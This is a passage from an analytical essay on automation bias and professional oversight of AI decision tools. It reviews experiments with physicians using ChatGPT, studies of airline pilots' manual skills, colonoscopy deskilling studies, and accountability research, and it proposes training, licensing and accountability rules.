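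Reichenbach and colleagues also examined the eleven students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis. Six had not opened all the readings they needed. One had opened them and could report that they contradicted the aid, but followed it anyway and could not give a clear reason. The other four had opened every reading but could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these said that the nitrogen flow was normal when it was far below normal. People can therefore fail to look, look but defer to the aid, or look without taking in what they see. A rule that makes a doctor open the scan before accepting the software's reading would not prevent the third error, but an exercise that makes the doctor write down what the scan shows might.

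Even without an earlier failure, only 20% of students here accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with 74% in the experiment by Bahner and colleagues. The test of unaided fault-finding may partly explain this, since a diagnosis is easier to check for someone who could have made it alone. But the two experiments differed in other ways, so this explanation is a guess.

### What an AI-literacy course leaves undone

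The students in Berlin had no careers at stake and no expertise in spacecraft. The most direct evidence on practising doctors who use generative AI concerns general AI-literacy courses. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out a trial to measure automation bias among physicians using GPT-4o, a model then available through ChatGPT. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports their results.

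The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on what large language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT's recommendation for each case or ignore it. Half of the physicians had access to error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. Three physicians who did not know which recommendations each participant had been given then scored the answers for the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps proposed.

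Physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3%. The physician's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% of cases with planted errors.

These averages understate the effect of a planted error, because half of the second group's cases had none. If those physicians did as well as the first group on their three error-free cases, they scored about 62% on the other three, 23 points lower. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the drop was presumably larger among those who read the wrong recommendations.

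In the trial, a substantial bias remained after 20 hours of AI training, but the trial cannot show whether the training reduced that bias, because every physician had taken the course. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 12 points, or 30. They might also have lost fewer, if the course had made its graduates more comfortable with ChatGPT. Testing the course's effect would require giving it to a random half of a group of physicians and running the same six cases on everyone. The trial also had no physicians working without ChatGPT, so part of the gap may reflect the good advice that the second group did not get on three cases, as well as any harm from the bad advice it did get.

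Literacy courses may help people use good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model performed well alone, and other recent work suggesting larger benefits when physicians also get AI-literacy training. If so, a course could be worth its cost because it helps physicians use correct recommendations better, even if it did little about wrong ones. A hospital should buy it for that reason and use other measures to protect against errors.

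### A warning that changes with the case

The same group then tried to reduce the bias by changing what physicians saw on screen. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 72 physicians to see ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations either alone or with two added cues. All of the physicians had some AI training. The trial's registry entry, as reproduced in FindATrial's *Behavioral nudges to reduce doctors' overreliance on AI diagnostic suggestions*, set the minimum at ten hours. Both groups worked through six cases, and this time both saw planted errors in three of them.

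Some physicians saw two cues. One was a general figure for ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, meant to set expectations. The other changed with each case. Three language models from different families rated the recommendation, and the screen showed their average rating as a number and a traffic light. Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The work is a preprint from June 2026, and the low end of the interval is a gain so small that few hospitals would pay for it.

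The score apparently covers all six cases, which makes it a better measure than most, because any correct recommendations that physicians rejected because of the cues would have reduced the gain. Since the first trial used a different model and made a different comparison, the 7.6-point gain does not show that the cues undo more than half of the 12-point loss found there.

A traffic light shows people where to direct their effort, which may explain why it might work when Skitka's "Verify" did not. "Verify" appeared every time, so a student who obeyed it had to check everything. The benchmark figure is also the same for every case, so it probably did less than the light, although the trial tested the two cues only together. A general accuracy figure could even increase reliance. The students in Skitka's first experiment underestimated their aid's reliability, and correcting them would have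 given them a reason to check it less.

The result depends heavily on the kind of error. The researchers wrote the wrong recommendations themselves, and other language models may detect planted mistakes quite easily. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake on a hard case, models trained on similar material may well make it too, and then the physician sees a wrong diagnosis with a green light beside it. The rating is also a decision tool, with its own *p*. A trial using ChatGPT's own errors would be a much harder test, and a buyer should want to see one before relying on such a system.

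Physicians in both groups of the trial had taken a course, and changing the display still helped, so some of the improvement cannot come from training. A hospital that adopts such a display will also need to add a lesson on when the light is wrong.

### What a rule can require

Training rules tend to specify hours, because hours are easy to audit. Both trials by Qazi's group defined an AI-trained physician in that way, and the first of them found that a 20-hour course can leave people following a good deal of bad advice. A rule could specify content at little extra cost to the inspector:

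- Training covers every function of the tool, with at least one failure of each. For software that both flags scans and suggests a diagnosis, trainees would meet a tumour it did not flag as well as a diagnosis it got wrong.
- The failures come from the tool's own record, such as reviewed overrides and errors the developer has reported, so that people practise on mistakes they are likely to meet.
- Most of the advice in the exercise is right. A tool that fails in every exercise teaches people to reject it.
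- Trainees commit themselves to an answer before they see the tool's, and state what the evidence shows before they accept or reject its advice.
- The instructor reveals each wrong output soon afterwards and points to the evidence that contradicted it.
- A short explanation of omission and commission errors comes first. On Skitka's evidence it will do nothing for omissions, but it takes five minutes.

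An ordinary medical school can already provide some of this training. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* describes a pilot in which 185 second-year students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then ranked the possible diagnoses for a case before and after getting access to a chatbot. Their accuracy rose with the chatbot. To give students practice with AI failures, the school would need to add cases in which the chatbot is wrong and tell students afterwards which ones those were.

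The rule must also specify when training expires. A new version of the software may fail in new ways, and the Berlin results suggest that practice on the old failures will not carry over, so a major update should require new exercises regardless of when professionals last trained. There is no good evidence on how often to repeat training between updates, though aviation's recurrent simulator checks offer one model.

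### Testing whether the training works

Attendance records and written exams are poor evidence that a course has worked. In Skitka's first experiment, 37 of the 40 students with the aid correctly recalled afterwards that it was not fully reliable and would have passed a quiz on automation bias, yet the 40 as a group had followed about two thirds of its wrong directives.

A regulator needs to observe decisions. Because a hospital can rarely train everyone at once, the simplest sound method is to draw lots for who trains first, then have both groups judge the same cases with the tool before the second group starts its training. Some of the tool's outputs are wrong, and the available evidence contradicts each wrong output. The assessors do not know who has had the training. Some of the errors should be of a kind that did not come up in the exercises, to test how well the training carries over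 to new kinds of error. An unannounced second round several months later would show how much of the training's effect lasts. By then the second group will also have been trained, so the first group's results are compared with its own earlier ones.

The test also has to include correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with members of the public and found the cadets less likely to follow wrong advice from an AI. They were no more likely to accept correct advice, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. Cadets differ from the public in many ways besides their training, so the comparison is weak evidence about the academy's teaching. But the cadets would have scored well on a test containing only wrong advice, which would have missed their more common error of rejecting correct advice.

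Including enough right advice in a trial is hard, because detecting a harmful change in *r* can take far more outputs than detecting a useful change in *a*. Suppose a course cuts *a* from 60% to 40%. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about 95 wrong outputs in each group, which is 16 people with six each. (The real number is higher, perhaps double, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other.) If the tool is wrong in 6% of cases, a rise in *r* from 3% to 4.3% would cancel the whole benefit, but detecting that rise takes about 3,300 right outputs in each group. A trial can therefore be big enough to show that a course reduces one kind of error while having almost no chance of detecting that it causes as many of the other.

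Measuring the two rates in different places avoids this problem. A department can measure *a* with seeded cases in a classroom. It can measure *r* from the override log of ordinary work, because right advice is plentiful there and a reviewer only has to judge the overrides. A department that makes 1,000 decisions a week with a tool that is right 94% of the time collects 3,300 right outputs in under a month. Comparing trained staff with colleagues still waiting for training, over the same weeks, would show whether the course had made people reject more good advice.

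Few small hospitals could do this, and they should not have to. A regulator or professional body could test a course once, with volunteers from several hospitals, and approve it for use with a named version of a tool.

The same six cases are too few to certify an individual. Suppose doctors pass if they follow no more than three of six wrong outputs. A doctor who follows 40% of wrong advice in the long run would fail about 18% of the time, and one who follows 60% would pass about 46% of the time. Six cases each are enough to judge a course when several dozen people take it, but a licensing board would need many more cases, or repeated tests over several years, to judge one doctor.

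## Keeping unaided skills current through licensing

Training people to catch a tool's mistakes only works if they can do the task without the tool. That ability can fade once the tool does the task every day, and people may not notice the loss until the tool fails. A single course can't prevent this, because the skill starts to fade again when people go back to work. Airline pilots therefore have to repeat certain exercises every two or three years to keep flying.

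*Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the pilots of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 relied on the auto-throttle to control their speed as they approached San Francisco in July 2013. They had set it up wrongly and did not realise that the aircraft was becoming too slow to stay in the air. It crashed, killing several passengers. The pilots' first failure was in watching the instruments rather than handling the controls, and experiments suggest that this is the more common weakness among pilots.

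### What airline pilots must practise

US law ties the practice to the aircraft. Section 121.423 of the federal aviation regulations, which eCFR's *Pilots* gives as it stood in July 2026, requires every airline pilot to complete a set of exercises for each type of airplane. The pilot has to:

- fly slowly by hand
- fly by hand without a reliable speed reading, the problem that began the Air France 447 accident
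- fly a departure and an arrival by hand on instruments
- recover from an upset, in which the aircraft is in an unsafe condition that could lead to loss of control
- recover from a full stall, in which the wings no longer produce enough lift
- recover from a bounced landing

A pilot must have done the last of these exercises within the past 36 months and all the others within the past 24. The training takes place in an advanced full flight simulator. An airline that can't get enough simulator time may ask the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, to approve another method. It must show how many simulator hours are available and what training doesn't fit into them. The approval lasts at most a year, and then the airline must ask again. The FAA also publishes recommended exercises for upsets, based on practices that manufacturers, airlines and labour organisations developed.

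Regulators differ on whether to require a set number of training hours. Ong and colleagues report that the European Union requires 48 simulator hours every three years. In the US, the FAA's *Advanced Qualification Program* (2017) describes a program with no set number of hours, in which an airline analyses what the job involves and then trains and tests pilots until they are proficient. The second approach is closer to what the evidence on training supports, but it works only if someone has defined proficiency.

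A few simulator sessions a year may still not be enough, so the FAA also wants pilots to fly by hand on ordinary flights. Its nonbinding guidance, *Flightpath Management* (2022), encourages airlines to let pilots hand-fly whole departures and arrivals, and sometimes an entire flight, when the weather and workload allow. The captain decides when hand-flying is sensible. The guidance warns that a policy of using automation all the time may erode manual skill. It advises against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless an airline has validated scientific evidence for the number.

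### Whether the pilots keep their skills

Leaving the decision to airlines and captains had not worked well before that guidance appeared. For *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use of Flight* (2016), the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General audited the FAA's supervision of pilot training and visited nine randomly chosen airlines. Two discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One of these told pilots to hand-fly only in "low-threat" environments, and its managers admitted that their pilots rarely, if ever, encountered such environments. Only two of the nine analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. FAA officials guessed that pilots used automation for 90% of flight time, but had no industry-wide data to check this.

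None of the nine airlines' initial simulator programmes stated how much time pilots had to spend on manual flying, and only 5 of 19 simulator plans mentioned monitoring, which means watching the flight path, the automation and the other pilot. Formal checks allowed some automation, so a pilot could pass after barely flying the aircraft by hand. One pilot who conducted these checks said that most candidates "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" to avoid mistakes.

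The auditors asked the FAA for measures of monitoring skill that airlines could use in training and checks. The FAA agreed to define monitoring duties but refused to base training on measurement. The audit predates both the section 121.423 exercises, which became compulsory in 2019, and the 2022 guidance on hand-flying, so it can't show how well pilots train today. But it shows that an airline can comply with a general duty to keep pilots proficient without knowing whether they are.

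As evidence that pilots had lost skill, the auditors cite a 2010 Flight Safety Foundation study of 30 experienced airline pilots who flew using only basic instruments. On a scale where 4 met the FAA's standard, their average scores ranged from 3.2 for take-offs down to 2.4 for holding patterns, the loops that aircraft fly while waiting to land. Yet 80% of these pilots said they typically hand-flew below 10,000 feet, so a pilot's own account of staying in practice is evidently a poor substitute for a test.

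Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, examined the physical and mental parts of flying separately. They put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, with an average of nearly 18,000 flight hours, in a simulator and took away different pieces of automation. The pilots had mostly kept their ability to read the instruments and work the controls. They seldom strayed from their course with the autopilot and the flight director (which shows how to move the controls) both switched off, though only two said they practised that way at least sometimes.

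Navigation was much worse. Without the flight management computer, pilots had to follow radio beacons, read a chart and remember what came next. They had all learned this thoroughly at the start of their careers but had not practised it recently. Only one of the 16 got through the arrival, the approach and the abandoned landing without a significant error.

| Navigation task without the computer | Pilots who made a significant error, of 16 |
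|---|---|
| Tuning the radio beacon | 1 |
| Setting the final course to the runway | 4 |
| Identifying the point for abandoning the landing | 7 |
| Staying above the minimum altitude | 3 |
| Flying the right heading after abandoning the landing | 6 |

Nearly all the pilots could still operate the beacon equipment. They made mistakes when they had to check their position and work out the next step, tasks the computer normally does. Four pilots even read the right altitude from the chart, said it aloud, and then failed to descend to it.

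Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the system that would have announced the failure. With one exception, every pilot noticed each time that something was wrong, but many did not follow it up. When the altimeter lagged, five of the 16 pilots made no visible check of the working altimeters, and all five strayed from their altitude. When the speed readings failed, 15 flew on until the stall warning went off. Half the pilots resolved the problem after at most two warnings, but the others had between 4 and 13.

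The experiment did not test the pilots before their years of automated flying, so it can't prove that their skills declined. An older study makes decay a likely explanation. In 1971, as Casner and colleagues describe, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' well-learned hand-eye skills held up, but their memory for procedures and ability to keep track of the aircraft declined significantly.

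Pilots might keep those mental skills by watching the automation attentively. Casner and colleagues asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Those whose thoughts wandered from the flight more often made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Perhaps these pilots had lost the skill because they had long ago stopped following what the computer was doing. They may equally have been less attentive people who would have done badly in any test that day.

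Recurrent practice did not obviously help either. The seven pilots who at least sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings at their airlines handled the failures no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines keep rehearsing the same few failures. In its 2022 guidance, the FAA accepts this point and suggests surprising pilots, for example with a hand-flown visual approach from 20 miles out without the usual aids. Professionals could likewise rehearse for a predictable licensing check, so passing it would not show that they had kept their unaided skills.

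### Whether doctors lose theirs

If mental skills fade faster than manual ones, that is a concern for medicine, because much of the work decision tools do for doctors is mental. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study that directly tested how doctors performed without AI after it had become part of their routine.

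*Augmentation or erosion?* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) is a retrospective study of 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres performed without AI. Some took place in the three months before the centres introduced software that highlights possible growths, and the rest in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The association remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

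Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but several others remain. Nobody assigned the procedures at random, the periods were short, and the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, for instance because doctors who had AI available used it for the patients they were most concerned about. Even a real fall in detection may not mean that doctors lost skill. Doctors used to seeing a box around each growth may look less carefully without one, and could recover as soon as they noticed.

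Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such fall. Thirteen doctors in Norway performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
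|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group performed significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval excludes a fall as large as the main Polish estimate, but not one of about five points.

Both results may be right. The experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it. The inexperienced ones did benefit, but they also gained about two years of experience during the study, which could have hidden a decline. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. In Poland, AI had become part of routine work and doctors presumably alternated between using it and working without it, whereas in Norway they no longer had it. A temporary lapse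 of attention would therefore show up in the Polish study but not in the Norwegian one.

This evidence does not settle whether AI deskills doctors, but it gives licensing boards a good reason to start measuring doctors' unaided skills.

Doctors who learn with AI from the start may never acquire the unaided skill. Ong and colleagues point to evidence that people who learn with AI tools gain shallower knowledge than those who study for themselves. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report the opposite for colonoscopy in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, where trainees who had learned with AI later had better quality measures. But their retrospective study covers six doctors, too few to separate the effect of the training method from that of the trainees' talent.

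### What medicine asks, and what Ong and colleagues want

Licensing rules for doctors differ between countries and, in the US, between states. Specialty bodies have begun to set out what doctors should know about AI. Pedersen and colleagues note, for example, that the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has published a curriculum on using AI safely and effectively. Ong and colleagues describe such efforts in medical education as inconsistent and say they have had little uptake so far. A specialty society also can't stop a doctor from working, so its curriculum has less force than the pilots' rule.

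Knowing about AI is also different from being able to work without it. Ong and colleagues see a clear gap in how clinicians' unaided skills are tested. The UK's diabetic eye-screening programme regularly tests the people who grade its images, but clinicians in routine practice do not face similar tests after passing their specialty exams. Nobody has scores for doctors comparable to the benchmark scores that developers publish for the software.

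The article, by clinicians and members of Lufthansa's flight-safety department, makes five proposals. It argues for them but does not report a trial of any.

Ong and colleagues' first proposal is to benchmark clinicians and require a minimum amount of unaided practice. Hospitals would set aside some cases for doctors to handle without AI and use the results as a baseline for spotting decline in the doctor or the software. They also suggest tracking how often doctors agree with the AI, but the unaided cases are more useful because an agreement rate reveals little on its own.

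The second is to teach students to reason independently first, and perhaps to keep AI tools out of their clinical work until they reach basic competence. Airbus did something similar in training for its A350, devoting the first simulator session to manual flying, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General. The third is a minimum standard of AI literacy with regular updating. The evidence from Pakistan suggests that doctors would still follow a good deal of wrong advice under such a standard.

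The fourth is simulation, in which clinicians would practise with AI that fails, discuss their decisions afterwards, and sometimes face unannounced "surprise breaks" when the AI is unavailable. Eye News, an ophthalmology magazine, describes the simulator training as mandatory and says it should extend to non-surgical work. The two exercises test different abilities, so doing well without the AI is little evidence that a doctor will notice when it is wrong. A doctor whose software is unavailable knows she is on her own and will probably concentrate, but one whose software has marked a tumour as clear gets no such signal.

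Finally, Ong and colleagues want clinicians to understand how a tool works in operational terms, as pilots must. A pilot who no longer understands what the automation is doing has to reduce it step by step, or switch it off, until the situation is clear again. But half-automated work can be harder than unaided work. When Casner and colleagues' pilots abandoned a landing by hand but kept the auto-throttle and flight director on, they missed 12 of 32 speed targets. With the flight director off as well, they missed 2. Clinicians would therefore need to practise in the intermediate settings too.

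### How far the analogy goes

Airlines have become much safer while this system developed. Ong and colleagues cite a passenger death rate that halves every decade. But aircraft and navigation also improved, and no trial has isolated the effect of recurrent checks. The case for copying these checks rests on the experiments above and the reasoning behind them, which applies much better to some medical work than to the rest.

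A requirement of 48 hours every three years takes each doctor 16 hours a year. For a hospital with 300 doctors, that is 4,800 hours a year, roughly the working time of three full-time doctors, before paying for instructors or equipment. Aviation has well-funded central bodies to organise such training, while healthcare's equivalents are more fragmented, as Ong and colleagues acknowledge. A hospital could spare that much time for a few high-risk tasks, but hardly for every task that involves software.

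A pilot trains for a particular type of aircraft, and one 747-400 behaves much like another. Patients vary far more, and a family doctor may use one tool for skin lesions, another for heart traces and a third for writing notes. Applying section 121.423 literally to medicine would require a separate set of exercises for each tool, repeated when the software changes. The tools' limits are also less clear than those of automatic landing systems, which pilots may use only within certified limits for wind and weather. A language model can produce a fluent wrong answer to any question, with no alert to show that it has gone beyond what it can do.

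Simulated tests of unaided skill are sometimes easier to arrange in medicine than in aviation. Full flight simulators are so expensive and scarce that US law provides for shortages, but a radiologist can be tested at an ordinary workstation, using old scans whose outcomes the hospital already knows. In ordinary screening, a radiologist would have to read about 9,000 mammograms to meet 50 cancers, while a test set can present 50 in an afternoon. Scores will probably be somewhat better than in real screening because cancers are so common in the set. Endoscopy is harder to test this way, since a recorded video shows whether a doctor can spot abnormalities but not how well they handle the instrument.

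Judging one person by real procedures is very slow. A hospital would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies from a single doctor before the software arrived and another 820 afterwards to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall like the Polish one. The Norwegian doctors aimed for at least 100 per phase.

The need for an unaided skill depends partly on whether the work can wait while a failed tool is repaired. Pilots can't wait in mid-air, and some medical work can't wait either, such as when software that controls an anaesthetic drifts outside its limits. A routine screening scan can usually wait a day. If outages were the only concern, a hospital could let its unaided mammogram reading lapse and buy a reliable backup.

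But professionals also need the skill to notice when a working tool is wrong, and this need arises every day. A radiologist who can't find a tumour alone is unlikely to find one that the software has missed. This reason for keeping unaided skills current weakens as the tool improves. In Skitka's flight experiment, people's corrections did barely any net good. If tests show that doctors' corrections of a particular tool do none, keeping every doctor in practice to make them is a poor use of their time. A board should be able to stop requiring a skill on such evidence, as long as enough specialists keep it to cover outages and check the software.

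### Choosing a rule

Requiring a minimum amount of unaided practice can harm patients in a way that requiring pilots to fly by hand mostly does not, because some patients go without a tool that might have helped them. Suppose inexperienced doctors like those in Norway did 100 of their 1,000 colonoscopies without AI. On the raw figures, they would miss polyps in about eight patients whose polyps they would have found with it. The experienced doctors would miss almost no additional polyps, since the software had not helped them. A flat quota therefore does the most harm to beginners' patients, but beginners also have the most to learn from unaided work.

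For images and written cases, a better option is to have the doctor record a first opinion before seeing the tool's. Every case provides unaided practice, no patient loses the benefit of the tool, and the first opinions show over time whether the doctor is getting worse. This method takes longer, and a doctor in a hurry may enter a careless first answer knowing the tool's answer will follow, so hospitals would need to compare the first answers with the final diagnoses from time to time. It doesn't suit colonoscopy, where the software marks growths while the doctor is looking.

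A licensing board could combine this with a periodic test for the few tasks where an unaided failure would do serious harm. The test would use cases the doctor has not seen and would switch the tool off, so that doctors could not rely on it as the pilots relied on the autopilot. Part of the test would switch the tool back on and include some wrong outputs, since people who read cases well alone may still defer to the tool. The interval between tests would be largely a guess. In a 1971 study, pilots' mental skills declined within four months, while the US rule for airline pilots allows an interval of 24 months, and no study of doctors gives a figure. A board could begin with a yearly test of volunteers and lengthen the interval if their scores held steady.

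The consequences of a poor score affect how honestly people take part. European airport screeners with low hit rates are retrained and retested, and the same approach would suit doctors better than immediate loss of a licence.

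## Choosing how professionals answer for their decisions

A professional who knows how a tool fails and has the skill to catch the failure may still accept its advice, because checking is tedious and nobody will ask about the decision. Accountability rules require professionals to explain their decisions to someone. Anyone who writes such a rule has to decide who hears the explanation, whether that person judges the reasoning or the result, which part of the job the professional answers for, and whether the professional knows all this before deciding. Experiments suggest that these choices determine whether accountability does any good, but a hospital policy that clinicians remain accountable for decisions made with AI specifies none of them.

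### What people answer for

*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) reports the clearest success, in an experiment that used the same kind of simulated flight as Skitka's NASA report. Some students expected to justify their overall performance afterwards. Others expected to justify the accuracy of their decisions, their response times or their steering, and a comparison group had nothing to justify. Students made fewer omission and commission errors when they were accountable for overall performance or accuracy, but not when they were accountable for response times or steering.

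The drop in omission errors is notable because Skitka's lesson about error had not reduced them. Expecting an interview may give people a reason to keep watching the gauges when the aid gives no alert. Holding students accountable for their response times did not reduce errors, so a radiology department that questions its doctors only about how fast they read scans may not reduce errors either.

For airline pilots, by contrast, imposed accountability made no significant difference in a simulator study that Mosier and colleagues published in 1998. The researchers then compared the pilots by how accountable they said they felt, regardless of what the experiment had demanded of them. Pilots who felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors.

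That second result is a correlation, because the researchers could control which pilots were held accountable but not which pilots felt accountable. A conscientious pilot may check more and also feel more accountable, without either causing the other. A pilot who has just caught several errors may also be more willing to say he felt accountable. And since the researchers found the pattern in a later analysis, it is more likely to be a fluke than a result they had predicted would be. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, describe a similar pattern in two groups of participants, but they too compared people by how accountable they felt.

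The failure of imposed accountability is also weak evidence, because a study of only about two dozen pilots could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Airline pilots already answer to examiners and employers, so one more interview may add little, whereas students in a laboratory normally answer to nobody. If that explains why the pilots' results differed from the students', new accountability rules will help most in jobs where people currently get no feedback on their decisions.

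In a later experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified enemies in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more identification errors, but accountability eliminated this difference. This may have happened because students with the worse aid improved, or because those with the better aid got worse, for instance by rejecting good advice. Few hospitals would buy a tool that was wrong even 20% of the time, and accountability might do less when there are few errors to catch.

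Wilkins (2019) points out in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last. Most of the experiments were short and had a researcher in the room posing as an authority figure. Wilkins removed that figure and had 40 people play a resource-sharing game with an AI partner, telling half of them to expect an interview and the other half that nobody was collecting data. The players who expected an interview shared more with the AI, but the combined score did not change significantly. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, which appears to describe the same experiment, adds that these players took more time. So accountability can change behaviour when no authority is watching, but here it slowed players down without clearly improving the combined score.

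### Who asks, and when

Far more research deals with people answering for decisions made without automated tools. Lerner and Tetlock reviewed it in 1999 and found that accountability improves thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. According to Wilkins's summary of the review, the benefits were greatest when people knew before deciding that they would have to explain themselves, and did not know their audience. In Lerner and Tetlock's account, it is mainly the audience's views that must be unknown. People who know what their boss wants to hear tend to say it, and people who have already committed to a decision put their effort into defending it.

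In a 1983 experiment by Tetlock, which Wilkins also describes, accountability reduced people's usual tendency to give too much weight to the first information they receive. This is particularly relevant to decision tools because a tool's recommendation is often the first thing on the screen.

Hospital staff usually know what the people they answer to think of the tool. If managers bought the software to shorten waiting lists, a doctor who has to explain her decisions to them will lean towards following it. If she answers to a head of department who distrusts AI, she will lean the other way. Answering to a reviewer from another hospital, whose opinion of the tool she does not know, would come closer to the conditions in the review. This arrangement costs more, and it only helps if staff hear about it before they start using the tool. An inquiry that begins after a patient has died is more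 likely to make staff defend their decisions than improve them.

### Process or outcome

Lerner and Tetlock's review favours process accountability, but later experiments have limited where this advice applies. In *The Effects of Process and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Process and Performance*, De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) found that process accountability produced better judgments than outcome accountability when people could simply add up separate cues, but not when the meaning of one cue depended on another, as it often does in diagnosis.

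In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to answer for their process, their results, both or neither. People who answered for their results made more accurate forecasts than those who answered for their process, and their lead grew over time. Answering for process made people better at sharing knowledge that others could use, and answering for both brought some of each benefit.

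Forecasters in a tournament answer many questions and usually learn the results within months. Radiologists rarely get such quick feedback, and one person's results depend mostly on chance. If one doctor makes 36 errors per 1,000 decisions by following wrong advice and a more careful colleague makes 24, the less careful doctor would still have the better record over 100 decisions nearly a quarter of the time. Outcome accountability therefore works better for whole departments, or for tasks with fast feedback, than for individual doctors.

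It can also distort decisions if the penalties are lopsided. Let *F* be the penalty a doctor expects for following wrong advice and *O* the penalty for overriding right advice. If she cared only about her own record, she would override whenever

chance that the tool is wrong > *O* / (*O* + *F*)

If a doctor considers only penalties, and they are equal for following wrong advice and overriding correct advice, she overrides the tool when she thinks it is more likely wrong than right. If the penalty for following wrong advice is nine times as large, she overrides whenever she thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the tool is wrong. This can easily cause more errors than it prevents. If staff get into trouble only for departing from the tool, they follow it even when they think it is probably wrong. Most doctors also care about their patients, so penalties will affect their decisions in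 the same direction but less than this calculation implies.

Process accountability weakens this pressure because a doctor who can show that she examined the evidence faces neither penalty. However, she may learn to document an examination she didn't carry out.

### Whether there is a real choice

Accountability also assumes that the person could have decided otherwise. Cummings warned in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that a decision aid could erode accountability by weakening its user's sense of moral agency. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how much that sense depends on the number of options a tool leaves open.

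In one experiment, 274 participants monitored an autonomous delivery drone through ten emergencies and had up to seven seconds to choose an action in each. A simulated AI greyed out unsafe actions, so that some people could choose among six and others among four, two or only one. Everyone could also reject all the actions. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash, and participants then rated how responsible they felt. Those with a single option felt less responsible than everyone else. Ratings did not differ significantly among those with two, four or six options.

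People with one option felt least responsible but also made the best decisions, since the AI was always right until that last crash. This is the opposite of the pattern among the 1998 pilots. A hospital would therefore learn little about how well its staff were deciding by asking how responsible they felt. It is also unclear whether people shifted responsibility to the AI. The paper's abstract reports no change in how responsible participants held it, but the results show a significant difference between those with one option and those with six.

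Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options as long as a meaningful choice remains. They object to pseudo-choices, such as having to either approve the only recommendation or do nothing. Their participants chose to do nothing in less than 2% of decisions. An official with ninety seconds for each file and one usable button faces much the same pseudo-choice. Asking her to explain bad decisions will mostly give people someone to blame, so before requiring explanations, a regulator should require that officials have enough time and authority to overrule the tool.

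### Recording a judgement before seeing the advice

A regulator could require professionals to enter their own opinion before the tool's answer appears. This can support accountability, as well as make an override log more informative and keep unaided skills in practice. In Tech Policy Press, a researcher explained why this order might matter. In the researcher's work, systems that gave direct answers were associated with growing reliance over time, and people then missed even obvious errors. That research did not test a rule requiring a first judgement.

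*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three designs meant to make people think with ordinary AI advice accompanied by explanations. One of the three required people to make a decision before they saw the advice. Taken together, the three designs led people to follow wrong advice less often, but did not eliminate the problem. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so staff can be expected to complain about a rule requiring such a design even if it works.

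The main drawback is the time it takes. If a first entry takes 30 seconds, 1,000 decisions take a little over eight extra hours. Suppose the tool is wrong in 6% of cases and the rule lowers the share of wrong advice that staff follow from 60% to 50%. The rule then prevents six errors, one for about every 80 minutes of extra work, provided that staff do not start rejecting more good advice. That time is easier to justify for cancer diagnoses than for appointment letters.

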